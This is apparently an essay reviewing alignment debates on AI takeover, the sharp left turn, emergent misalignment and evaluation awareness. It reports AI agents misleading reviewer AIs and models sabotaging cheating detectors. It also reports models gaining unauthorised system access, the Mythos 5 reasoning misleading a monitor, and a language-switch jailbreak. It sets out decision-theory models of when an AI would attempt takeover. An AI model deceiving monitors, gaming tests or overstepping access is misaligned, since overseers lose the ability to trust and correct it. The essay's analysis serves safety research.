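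The contest favored the agents. The humans had up to eight hours to propose an idea but could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is better evidence that agents can try many ideas cheaply, since each agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the humans were paid $150. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans.

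These experiments suggest that AI became able to help with well-defined alignment problems before it became able to take over. They provide less evidence about the harder parts of the work, because agents can't try to reduce a fault until there is a reliable test for it. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may show up only in tasks lasting days, which would slow every experiment. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

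### Checking the research

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that AI could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety research even if it has no wish to deceive anyone. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps show that the next is safe. The plan requires the gap between generations to be small enough for current models to do the necessary research. But somebody still has to combine the research into a judgment about the next model, and that judgment is hard to check.

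Separate pieces of evidence that a model is safe can share a mistake. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, all ten would be misleading only about once in ten million cases. If all ten relied on the same doubtful assumption about how models behave, the chance could be 20%. AIs that do safety research are especially likely to share assumptions if they had the same training, and they can write far more papers than people have time to examine.

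Rewarding research that looks correct can also leave only the mistakes that people miss, and some of these may be unlike any a human colleague would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could let the model being tested work out what the test is for.

Other sciences correct many of their errors by trying things and seeing what happens. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot rely on this, because researchers might discover a mistaken safety judgment by releasing a dangerous model. Their objection matters less while models are too weak to do much harm.

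Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where researchers can check whether an experiment works, whether another team gets the same result and whether a proof is correct. He accepts that answers to conceptual questions, which people can settle only by thinking about them, are harder to check. But he expects a large supply of automated experimental work to lead to better ways of checking everything else, such as using one AI to criticise another's arguments.

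The disagreement is partly about how far experiments can reduce the need for difficult judgments. An experiment can show that a training method reduces lying on a test, but someone still has to judge what this implies about a more capable model in untested situations. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on research problems that humans solved after an AI's training data ended. This would show whether the AI reaches the right conclusions, and whether reviewers who don't know the answer can tell when it is wrong.

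## Why smooth growth can still end in sudden failure

People can correct mistakes in alignment only while they can still overpower the AI they have made. If a model tries to take control and fails, its developers can study what went wrong, but if a slightly stronger model succeeds, nobody can correct the mistake. This could happen even if capability grew smoothly from one model to the next.

### The critical attempt

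The critical attempt is the first time somebody runs a system able to cause an irreversible catastrophe, so people could not correct a mistake afterwards. AI can reach this point without a sudden jump in capability. Society's computer security, monitoring and ability to shut machines down determine the strongest hostile AI it could withstand. While the most capable AI is below that level, people can recover from the harm a misaligned AI does. Steady growth can carry AI past that level, and people's safety then depends on what the AI chooses to do.

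Suppose capability starts at 100 and rises by 20 points a year, while resistance starts at 160 and rises by 8. The gap closes by 12 points a year, so capability catches up after five years, without any change in either growth rate. If capability rose by 40 points a year and resistance still rose by 8, capability would catch up in less than two years. If capability rose by 20 points a year and people raised resistance by 20 as well, capability would never catch up.

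In practice the crossing would be blurred. An attempted takeover might have a 5% chance of success well below the crossing point, 50% at it and 95% well above it. The chance can rise smoothly, but each attempt either succeeds or fails. If early attempts each have a 10% chance of success, on average nine in ten will fail and provide a useful warning, while one in ten will be a catastrophe. Three such attempts, if independent, have a 27% chance of producing at least one success.

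*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, illustrates irreversibility with the fall of France in 1940. France had built a hugely expensive line of forts but left a gap at the Ardennes forest. Its commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the forest, which would give them time to move troops there. The Germans got through before France could respond. Although the invasion was continuous, with one battalion crossing after another, and France had learned a great deal from the previous war, France had no chance to rebuild its defences between the first battalion and the next.

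A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes such disasters as a race between how fast something goes off course and how fast people can correct it. France misjudged both rates. On this account, whether AI progress is smooth matters less than whether people can respond faster than the danger grows.

A mistake can also destroy the means of correcting it. Engineers could repair the Viking 1 lander on Mars only by sending it software updates. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, and the engineers never regained contact. A small error in AI training could do similar damage if it made a model resist further training.

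None of this makes failure likely by itself. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, notes that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is relying on it not to contain a deadly poison, and could not learn from being wrong. The sip is safe because poison is so unlikely. People have also succeeded at very difficult things on the first try, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. The pessimistic argument therefore needs the further premise that practice on weaker AI will not be similar enough.

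Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but has complained that Yudkowsky often blurs this with the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky says that people do learn from weaker systems but doubts that they will learn enough. One commenter compares the misunderstanding to being asked whether an artist will sell enough paintings to pay this month's rent and answering that selling paintings brings in money. Another commenter replies that the disagreement is then about quantities, and that Yudkowsky's historical analogies do little to establish how much of what people learn will carry over.

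### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Clara Collier objected in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, that their certainty depends on a sudden leap that they barely defend. If AI progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she wrote, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal."

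Max Harms of MIRI replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's argument requires only an AI strong enough to win, however gradually people develop it. He points out that in the book's takeover story, the AI undergoes an intelligence explosion only after it controls the planet. He compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers have noticed late. Spacecraft exist and past missions have taught engineers a lot, but there is time for only one attempt to deflect it.

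Harms tries to give the strongest version of Collier's argument, which is that people might practise on weaker AIs, failing often and improving, before they have to align the strongest. He agrees that this would help, and he favours a long, slow period of it. But he says it gives people several attempts at related and probably easier goals, and only one at the goal itself. It also helps only if alignment work on earlier AIs is still relevant to later ones.

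In a reply under Harms's essay, Collier withdrew her most extreme description of what the book assumes but kept her main objection, which is that Harms takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. In her view, no level of intelligence is enough by itself, because success also depends on what the AI is up against. A plan that relies on engineered diseases, for example, might fail for lack of laboratory data, and the biologists she has consulted are very sceptical that an AI could skip the slow experiments. She expects a wide range of systems that surpass human experts but cannot defeat humanity single-handedly. The outcome in that range would depend heavily on how people respond.

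Collier's review was about the shape of the capability line on the two-line graph, whereas her reply is about how high society's resistance is. The reply is the stronger argument. If resistance is high, people have more time with systems that are superhuman but containable, and the lines might never cross. But if they do cross, Harms is right that there is a first time, even when growth is smooth.

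Some evidence supports a wide range. Collier notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a "village idiot" and that of Einstein, but AI has spent years there. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), largely defends the book but calls this interval a major source of hope. He expects it to last years, not decades. But the interval concerns ordinary intellectual ability, so it is weaker evidence of how far above Einstein an AI must be before it can defeat everyone else.

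Much of society's resistance may have to come from AI. A bank might need a superhuman AI to defend it from superhuman hackers, and a company might need one AI to supervise another. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that could take over alone from a group of AIs that could take over if they cooperated. Defensive AIs reduce the first danger, but they create the second if people cannot stop them from coordinating. He recommends keeping any AI from ever being able to take over alone and researching how to prevent AIs from conspiring. He also recommends using conventional technology and AI tools without goals of their own where possible.

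### Whether safeguards fail abruptly

The disagreement over the book was also about Sable, its fictional AI. A company called Galvanic lets Sable think for sixteen hours overnight, using a new method that applies far more computation to its reasoning. Sable realises that it could acquire new skills and escape its constraints, and works out how. In Collier's reading, Sable wakes up with new abilities and desires, so the story is about a discontinuity, whether or not that was intended.

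A commenter disagreed with her on several details. The book says that earlier models had also thought about avoiding retraining, as Sable does, but couldn't act on those thoughts. Sable is the product of three technical advances, which the commenter compared to the several large advances between two recent generations of OpenAI's models. The commenter argued that any story of continuous progress must include a first AI that can make such a plan work.

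Another commenter conceded to Collier that Sable develops a new way of thinking, which makes it more capable and stops Galvanic's monitoring tools from working. But the story could have gone almost the same way if the change had scrambled Sable's reasoning without making it more capable. A monitor that recognises dangerous thoughts expressed in one set of concepts may miss the same thoughts expressed in another. The commenter's example is a humourless supervisor watching a model that has just discovered sarcasm. The model's words look much the same, but the supervisor no longer understands what they mean.

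People often use "sudden" to mean either a jump in general capability or an abrupt failure of safeguards. Safeguards can fail abruptly while capability rises smoothly, because a safeguard often depends on one specific feature of a model, such as readable reasoning. The book mentions a mild real case in which companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and users later found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the refusals. The training had not covered that situation, so the safeguard could fail without any leap in intelligence.

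Collier accepts that safeguards sometimes fail, but objects to the book's claim that an AI's "deep capabilities" must eventually defeat its developers' "shallow tricks". She says this conclusion follows mostly from the choice of adjectives. Some safeguards have worked well, and whether the next one holds depends on the safeguard and the AI. Past failures are good evidence that developers will make more mistakes, but they don't establish that every safeguard must fail.

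### Certain doom and substantial risk

According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Will MacAskill raised an objection similar to Collier's, that the book relies on a discontinuity in capability. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that critics had misunderstood the authors, who consider present alignment work insufficient, not irrelevant. Harms makes the same correction. He imagines Yudkowsky saying that even a smooth decade of progress would end in disaster, because the problem is very hard and civilisation is too badly organised to solve all of it.

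MacAskill asked in reply how anyone could be so confident that the work would be insufficient, especially if it included help from near-human AI and any extra time people gained. Bensinger had also argued that a person can hardly be more than 90% sure that every part of the optimistic story holds, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill said this was a different claim from the book's. He has put the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1% to 10%, and he still regards it as enormously important.

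A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on what "insufficient" means. Suppose the first AI able to take over could have any of twenty faults, each enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that work on weaker systems has some chance of removing each fault beforehand, independently of the others.

| Chance of removing each fault | Chance of removing all twenty |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
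| 95% | 36% |
| 99.5% | 90% |

At 80%, people have learned a great deal, but disaster is still almost certain. At 99.5%, the risk of disaster is one in ten, which most people would find intolerable in an aeroplane. The calculation doesn't assume a sudden leap in capability. Such a leap would be one reason to expect a low figure in the left-hand column, but a short deadline or faults that don't exist in weaker models could also be reasons.

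There can be a critical attempt, with a substantial risk of failure, even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. But claiming that failure is nearly certain requires a strong reason to think that lessons from weaker systems will fall far short. Collier is right to demand such a reason, and right that a radical discontinuity would provide one. Yudkowsky and Soares could also provide one by showing that the problem is extremely difficult or that people will handle it very badly. Gradual progress makes their certainty harder to justify, but it doesn't make the danger small. Collier herself says in her reply to Harms that she would agree there is an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying.

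The pessimists' case allows that alignment may be solvable. Yudkowsky thinks human scientists could solve it if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, the usual conditions of science. In the terms used earlier, his pessimism is mostly about practical difficulty, in large part because failure would be irreversible.

### Behaving well until it can win

The strongest reason to doubt that lessons from weaker AIs carry over to stronger ones is that an AI might behave well only because it is too weak to gain by behaving badly. Yudkowsky compares this to testing whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by first lending them ten. A thief who can think ahead will return the ten dollars. The test fails because the same person has far more to gain by stealing the billion.

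The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, uses the example of making a co-worker named Bob dictator of a country. Testing whether Bob abuses his power as the mock dictator of a town would reveal little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople are watching him and can throw him out.

Some simple decision theory shows how this could make behaviour change suddenly. Let V be how much an AI values a successful takeover, S how much it values what it gets by continuing to cooperate, and p its chance of success. If a failed attempt gets it nothing, trying is worthwhile when:

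pV > S, or p > S/V

Suppose an AI's chance of successfully taking over starts near zero and rises by one percentage point a month. If the AI values cooperation half as much as victory, it will cooperate for about four years, then attempt a takeover as soon as its chance passes 50%. Its abilities and goals will have barely changed in the previous month, but attempting a takeover will now have a higher expected value than cooperating.

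The ratio S/V also determines whether developers get a warning. If the AI would get 5% as much from cooperating as from victory, it tries to win as soon as its chance passes 5%, and will usually fail, which warns developers. If it would get 90% as much, it waits until its chance passes 90%, and will usually succeed. An AI that expects its chances to improve may wait even longer, unless it expects its developers to replace it first. Suppose it has a 50% chance of winning now, an 80% chance next year, and a 50% chance of surviving unchanged until then. It does better to act now, because waiting gives it only a 40% chance overall.

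Early warnings are most likely to come from AIs that are impatient, about to be replaced or overconfident. This fits an argument by the researcher Sam Marks, in a comment on Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it. If developers train many models with different goals, some may try deception too early and reveal the danger. But these warnings would come mainly from the less patient models, and developers might fix those without fixing the patient ones.

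MacAskill's review apparently contains a more hopeful argument, which Mowshowitz reads as saying that risk-averse AIs might settle for a salary instead of gambling on a takeover. In the inequality, a better deal increases S, so fewer takeover attempts are worthwhile. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI would find the deal pitiful. Even if the deal worked, it would have a drawback, because any AI that still rebelled would do so only when it had a very good chance of winning.

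An AI can behave well for strategic reasons without years of secret plotting. Harms suggests that an AI too weak to take over might never seriously consider it, because doing so would not help it achieve its goals. A test that looked directly for hidden plans would then correctly find none. The first dangerous AI could also be the first to put much effort into scheming, though Harms leaves open whether it will be.

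Good behaviour also becomes weaker evidence of alignment as a misaligned AI gets better at imitating it. If an aligned model passes a test 99% of the time and a patient misaligned model passes it 98% of the time, each pass raises the odds of alignment by only about 1%. A hundred independent passes would multiply the odds by less than three. Developers already have a mild version of this problem when models recognise that an audit is a test.

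Developers could try to make a weaker AI believe that it has a real opportunity to take over. But according to the supplement, people may not be able to fool a stronger one. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, might avoid this problem by revealing what the model would do, but developers would still have to extrapolate from the models they had studied to more capable ones. The supplement compares them to engineers who rely on Newton's physics for a journey near the speed of light after it has passed every test at lower speeds.

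The comparison assumes that the theory breaks down before the destination. Nobody knows yet whether theories of AI goals will, and the size of the steps matters. A slightly stronger model can understand little more than its predecessor, but gaining a first real chance of victory may change its incentives a great deal. Small steps in capability cannot break that change into safe stages unless failed attempts or better ways of reading a model's goals reveal it early.

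### The sharp left turn

Soares's "sharp left turn", in which capabilities generalize further than alignment does, is a different reason to expect good behaviour to fail. The training that made the AI seem aligned stops having the intended effect, whereas in the strategic case the AI's goals stay the same and its opportunities change.

Soares imagines a team called OpenMind that trains its AI in games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals that its operators describe in English, to let them shut it down, and to answer moral questions correctly. The team concludes that alignment was easy. When the AI then starts to master unfamiliar subjects, it still forms accurate beliefs but no longer accepts shutdown, even though it was trained to do both.

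Soares argues that a system that gets better at achieving goals has reason to keep its beliefs accurate, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal. It also has reason to find a way around shutdown, because accepting shutdown gets in the way of almost any goal. Yudkowsky adds that failed predictions correct mistaken beliefs, but nothing corrects a goal that matches the intended one in every training situation and differs from it elsewhere.

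Human evolution is the main example both of a continuous process producing a sudden jump in capability and of goals failing to carry over after the jump. People object to Soares that a slightly weaker AI in other hands would keep any one system from taking control of the future. He replies that natural selection was also continuous, yet humans sharply broke the earlier trends in how fast animals travelled, how high they flew and how much they carried. He also uses condoms to show that humans became far more capable without adopting the goal that selection had favoured, passing on their genes.

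Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that a peculiarity of evolution can explain humans' sudden success without a sudden improvement in their brains. An animal's brain learns constantly, but nearly all of that learning disappears when the animal dies, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Once humans could use language and culture to hand down most of what they learned, knowledge accumulated very quickly by evolutionary standards.

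AI developers do not throw away each generation's learning in this way. Training directly changes the network that does the thinking, and language models start with a vast amount of knowledge that humans wrote down. If humans leapt ahead mainly because they removed a bottleneck in passing on knowledge, and AI has no similar bottleneck, the human case is a poor reason to expect AI to leap ahead too.

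Other researchers have disputed both Pope's history and his conclusion. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply prompted by his essay winning first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, calls his account of lost learning misleading about evolutionary history. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that a case can still be evidence about others even when we can explain it. Otherwise, people would have to discard most historical comparisons, because they usually understand something about why each event happened.

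Steven Byrnes objects more specifically in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that human progress involves not only passing on ideas but also judging which ones make sense and building on those that survive. He gives the example of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. An AI that could do all of this well might go far beyond its training, even if it had started with everything humans know.

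Byrnes's account also suggests how the second half of Soares's idea could happen gradually. As humans accumulated knowledge, they created options that hadn't existed when natural selection shaped their desires, such as ice cream, video games and birth control. An AI's discoveries could likewise give it, one at a time, options that its safety training didn't cover. If these changes were slow and visible enough, developers could keep updating the training, which makes the gradual version less dangerous than the one Soares describes.

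The evolution analogy is also a limited guide to alignment because AI developers are trying to produce particular goals, whereas evolution was not trying to do anything, as Harms grants in *Max Harms's Shortform*. Soares also accepts that developers who foresee a difficulty have a better chance than natural selection did. The human example shows that optimising for one thing can produce minds that care about others, but not how often this will happen when developers can inspect the result and change the method.

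Soares anticipated the objection that his view can't be proven wrong. He expects models to get better at answering moral questions before the sharp left turn, so he doesn't count that improvement as evidence against it. He says a deeper understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn might also change it, but he could not specify those levels in advance. This makes the matter hard to settle with evidence from current models. The uneven progress described earlier is some evidence against a sudden gain in everything at once, but the good behaviour of current models is much weaker evidence against his view because he predicted it.

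### Losing control without an attempt

People could also lose control without any AI making a leap or launching a sudden bid for power. Christiano, who expects gradual progress, described two ways this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). Society goes out with a whimper in one and with a bang in the other. A sudden improvement in AI doesn't cause the bang.

The slow failure begins because machine learning is best at achieving what people can measure. A police department, for instance, can measure reported crimes more easily than actual crimes. At first, AI that improves these measures also improves people's lives. As it becomes more capable, it finds more ways to improve the measures without improving lives, perhaps by discouraging victims from reporting crimes. People notice some of these problems and add new measures, and the AI gets better at satisfying those too.

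In this scenario, people gradually find it harder to understand or change what is happening, while official figures continue to look good. This can happen without any particular system seeking power or any particular day being the critical attempt. Gradual progress may be little help, because correcting mistakes usually depends on somebody noticing that a result is bad.

In Christiano's other story, some AI systems do come to seek influence, and they behave well because this is the best way to get it. Society increasingly relies on them to run companies, infrastructure and weapons. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster puts everything under strain. Some systems stop cooperating, which adds to the disorder and gives others a reason to do the same. People may find that so much has failed at once that they can't recover, even though the AIs might be no more capable than they were a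 week earlier.

Carlsmith gives a similar account of how AIs could disempower people without coordinating. A period of human weakness could make seizing power worthwhile for many AIs at once, and one visible rebellion could encourage others to join. Cutting off communication between the AIs would not prevent this, since they would all be responding to the same events. He thinks failures spread over a long period are easier to stop. If two AIs escape six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets going, but they could hardly do that if the escapes were days apart.

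In Christiano's stories, the resistance line on the graph can also fall. As people hand over work to AI, they may lose the skills and equipment they would need to manage without it. Suppose capability stops at 100 and society's resistance starts at 160 but declines by 15 points a year. The lines cross after four years, even though AI has not improved. To prevent that, people would have to keep paying for human staff and backup systems they almost never use, and every year the AI worked well would make the expense harder to defend.

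## How models acquire values and whether faults are visible

Two companies could follow the same capability curve and still have very different chances of aligning their models. Their models' values may generalize differently, so that both models behave well in training but only one continues to in situations unlike any it trained on. One company may also be better able to notice when its model stops behaving well.

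### A concept that models may learn anyway

Models might acquire good values with little extra effort. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth considers a model trained only to predict, as a language model is in the first stage of its training. People's values affect what they do and write, so a model that predicts people well must contain information about those values. However, later training can use that information only if the model represents human values simply enough. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would also contain that person's values, but nobody could find them in it.

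Wentworth thinks this is likely, and uses trees as an example. Neural networks often develop a simple internal signal that responds to trees without being taught the concept, and this happens across a fair range of designs. He calls such a concept a natural abstraction. It keeps the information about a thing that matters at a distance and drops the rest, such as the position of each cell. A network with limited capacity has to compress the world, so different networks tend to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth expects "human" to be one of these concepts and to include human values, much as the concept of a tree includes branching patterns. He gave this about a 70% chance. He has since become more confident that the things people care about are natural concepts, but he is less sure about values themselves.

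The next stage is training on human feedback, which is always a flawed measure of what people want. Wentworth's hope depends on those flaws. If the feedback is noisy, a model that already represents human values can predict it well by using that representation. Training may then never lead the model to predict the raters themselves, mistakes included, even though that would work slightly better. So the feedback has to be accurate enough to point to human values but too noisy for the model to learn how the raters decide. Wentworth said such feedback might not exist, and he put the chance of success at 10–20% even if the model had a simple representation of human values. He gave the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term.

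Training could also stop favouring good values as models improve. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model relying on its concept of human values predicts the raters' verdicts 90% of the time. A weak model that tries to predict the raters directly, including their fondness for long and confident answers, might be right only 80% of the time, so training favours the values. As models get better, the accuracy of direct prediction might rise gradually to 91%. Training would then begin to favour modelling the raters, which would produce an AI that aims to please them. Steady improvement could therefore turn good values into bad ones without a sudden jump in capability.

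If alignment by default works, Wentworth considers the result close to a best case. The AI would pursue human values themselves, not an approximation, so it could help design its successors without each generation magnifying the errors of the last. But he adds that people would have no sure way of knowing whether it had worked. They would try various kinds of training and keep the models that looked good, which would also select for models that only appear good.

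### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, offers a more recent theory of where a model's values come from. In this account, a language model learns to predict text partly by learning to simulate the people and characters in it. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to. On this view, the way to predict how a model will behave in a new situation is to ask what sort of character the Assistant has become.

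When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a few words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues also describe work that found a pattern of internal activity associated with being an assistant. The same pattern exists in models before any assistant training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

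The theory makes it more plausible that alignment will happen by default, though it doesn't imply that it will. Developers would not have to build decent values from nothing, because the training text already describes plenty of decent people. A badly behaved model would probably have recognisable faults, such as ambition or resentment, which researchers could look for inside it. Developers could also add better role models to the text. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI made the assistant behave better, and more descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse.

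Marks and colleagues don't know how complete the theory is. If a network also contains some goal-directed process that belongs to no character, giving the Assistant good values will not make the whole system safe. In one experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message about a coin toss. Heads meant the model would get a task it liked, and tails one it strongly disliked. It continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the experiment, the same model without its assistant training usually gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had evidently affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

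Much heavier training on tasks would also give a network more opportunity to develop goals from scratch, as game-playing programs do. Marks and colleagues think the theory might become less useful, though they had not noticed this happening during 2025, when this kind of training grew greatly.

### Small changes in training

If training selects a character, a small amount of the wrong training could select a bad one. The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, further on 6,000 programming examples. In each one, the assistant answers an ordinary request with code that contains a security flaw, which it doesn't mention. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or AI.

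The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

The flawed code was not enough to cause this by itself. In another version of the examples, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's answers were the same, but the model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues would expect this, because somebody who slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, or at least careless of other people, while somebody who writes them for a class is being helpful. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who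 found a feature inside GPT-4o that largely controlled the effect. Adjusting the feature strengthened or weakened the misbehaviour, and it was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters.

This training would have hardly changed GPT-4o's capabilities, because a large model learns very little from a few thousand examples of bad code. Yet it changed the model's behaviour on subjects far from programming. Such changes are one reason Shah advises testing a model's inclinations again before every release.

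No company would deliberately train a model to deceive programmers, as that experiment did. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025) studied something much closer to ordinary training. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for instance by making a broken program appear to pass its tests. Anthropic's researchers gave a model documents that described several ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Claude's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

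The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had intended. At that point in training, its scores rose sharply on every measure of misalignment they used, although they had not trained it in any of the other behaviors these measured. When they asked the finished model to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

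This is the clearest case of abrupt change, though the change took place over one training run. The model learned a narrow trick, and much of its other behaviour changed at the same time, but it did not suddenly become far more capable. A developer who tested the model at intervals during training could see this happen, but one who tested only finished models might find two releases of very similar ability, one trustworthy and one not. The researchers had supplied the documents on cheating, so the experiment was partly artificial and doesn't show how often such a change would happen without them.

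Further training on conversations, a conventional remedy, made the model behave well in conversation, but it continued to misbehave when working on tasks by itself. The researchers had more success by adding a sentence to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. The model still cheated on nearly all of them, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Cheating with permission is weak evidence of bad character. Broad generalization can therefore help developers too, since a small change to the instructions prevented most of the wider misalignment.

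Researchers found these effects by experiment, and nobody has a theory that would reliably predict the next one. Pachocki of OpenAI considers generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. As models become smarter, they work with more abstract ideas and in settings further from their training, so it becomes harder to know which lessons they will apply. He distinguishes between an AI's trying to accomplish the goal it has been given and its holding to good principles even when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar, and he thinks the second matters more in the long run.

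Pachocki sees weaknesses in both of the main ways of training models to behave well. The first is to reward good behaviour while the model learns to achieve goals. This works very well on average but can fail in situations the training did not cover. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that violated the spirit of their training. The second way is to build on the good characters a model has learned from text, as the persona theory recommends. Pachocki worries that enough training on very hard objectives will teach such a model to bend its good-sounding thoughts towards whatever conclusion lets it succeed.

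He describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that alignment may not stay far enough ahead of intelligence. If it doesn't, even a gradual rise in capability could take models steadily further from the situations in which their values are reliable.

### Tests that a model recognises

Without a theory of generalization, developers have to rely on testing, and Pachocki thinks that the ability to check alignment is at present arguably more important than the training methods themselves. A test is less informative if the model recognises it. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of the situations that it takes to be real, recognises a share r of its tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The testers will observe misbehaviour at a rate of:

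observed rate = p(1 − r)

Suppose a model misbehaves 40% of the time when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 20% of them. If the next model has the same tendency to misbehave but recognises 95% of the tests, they will see it in 2%. A graph would show a tenfold improvement, but the model would behave no better in real use.

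A model might behave better in tests because it has a secret plan and is waiting for its chance, or simply because it has learned to be careful in situations that look like tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers were fairly relaxed about this behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning that people also behave better when they think somebody cares. That may be right about the motive, but it doesn't make the test results any more useful.

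Models' awareness of tests has varied between releases rather than rising steadily. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to remark without prompting that it might be in a test. This fits Anthropic's report that it had removed training data that made the model suspicious. But Transformer reports that Claude Mythos Preview seemed more aware of tests than Opus 4.6.

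Models can also recognise more than they remark on. In a later round of tests, AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, which it considered its most encouraging result. But when asked, every model AISI tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Written reasoning can make up for some of this, because it may show developers whether a model refrained from something because it was wrong or because somebody might be watching. OpenAI has tried to keep this reasoning honest by rewarding its models for their results and not for what they write while thinking, so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in their reasoning. Pachocki says this is the main reason OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users, since there would have been pressure to make it presentable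 if customers could read it.

Besides models' growing ability to solve problems without writing anything down, Pachocki gives two reasons why monitoring their written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning. He doesn't regard the decline as irreversible, and OpenAI is working on monitors that combine the written reasoning with signals from inside the network. But he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress in general.

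Readable reasoning can also mislead people. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it on. They had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic said at first that they seemed to have believed this, and it treated the incidents mainly as operational failures.

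By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 had seen extensive evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards letting it continue.

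Anthropic then checked whether a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have caught the incidents. It would have missed the one with Mythos 5. The model's reasoning was visible, but it was a poor guide to what the evidence showed, and it misled the monitor too. Other safeguards would have stopped the model, including the filters that Anthropic normally puts on its public models but had switched off for the tests.

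### The investigation of Claude Mythos 5

Mythos 5 also tried to attack a real software project during the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

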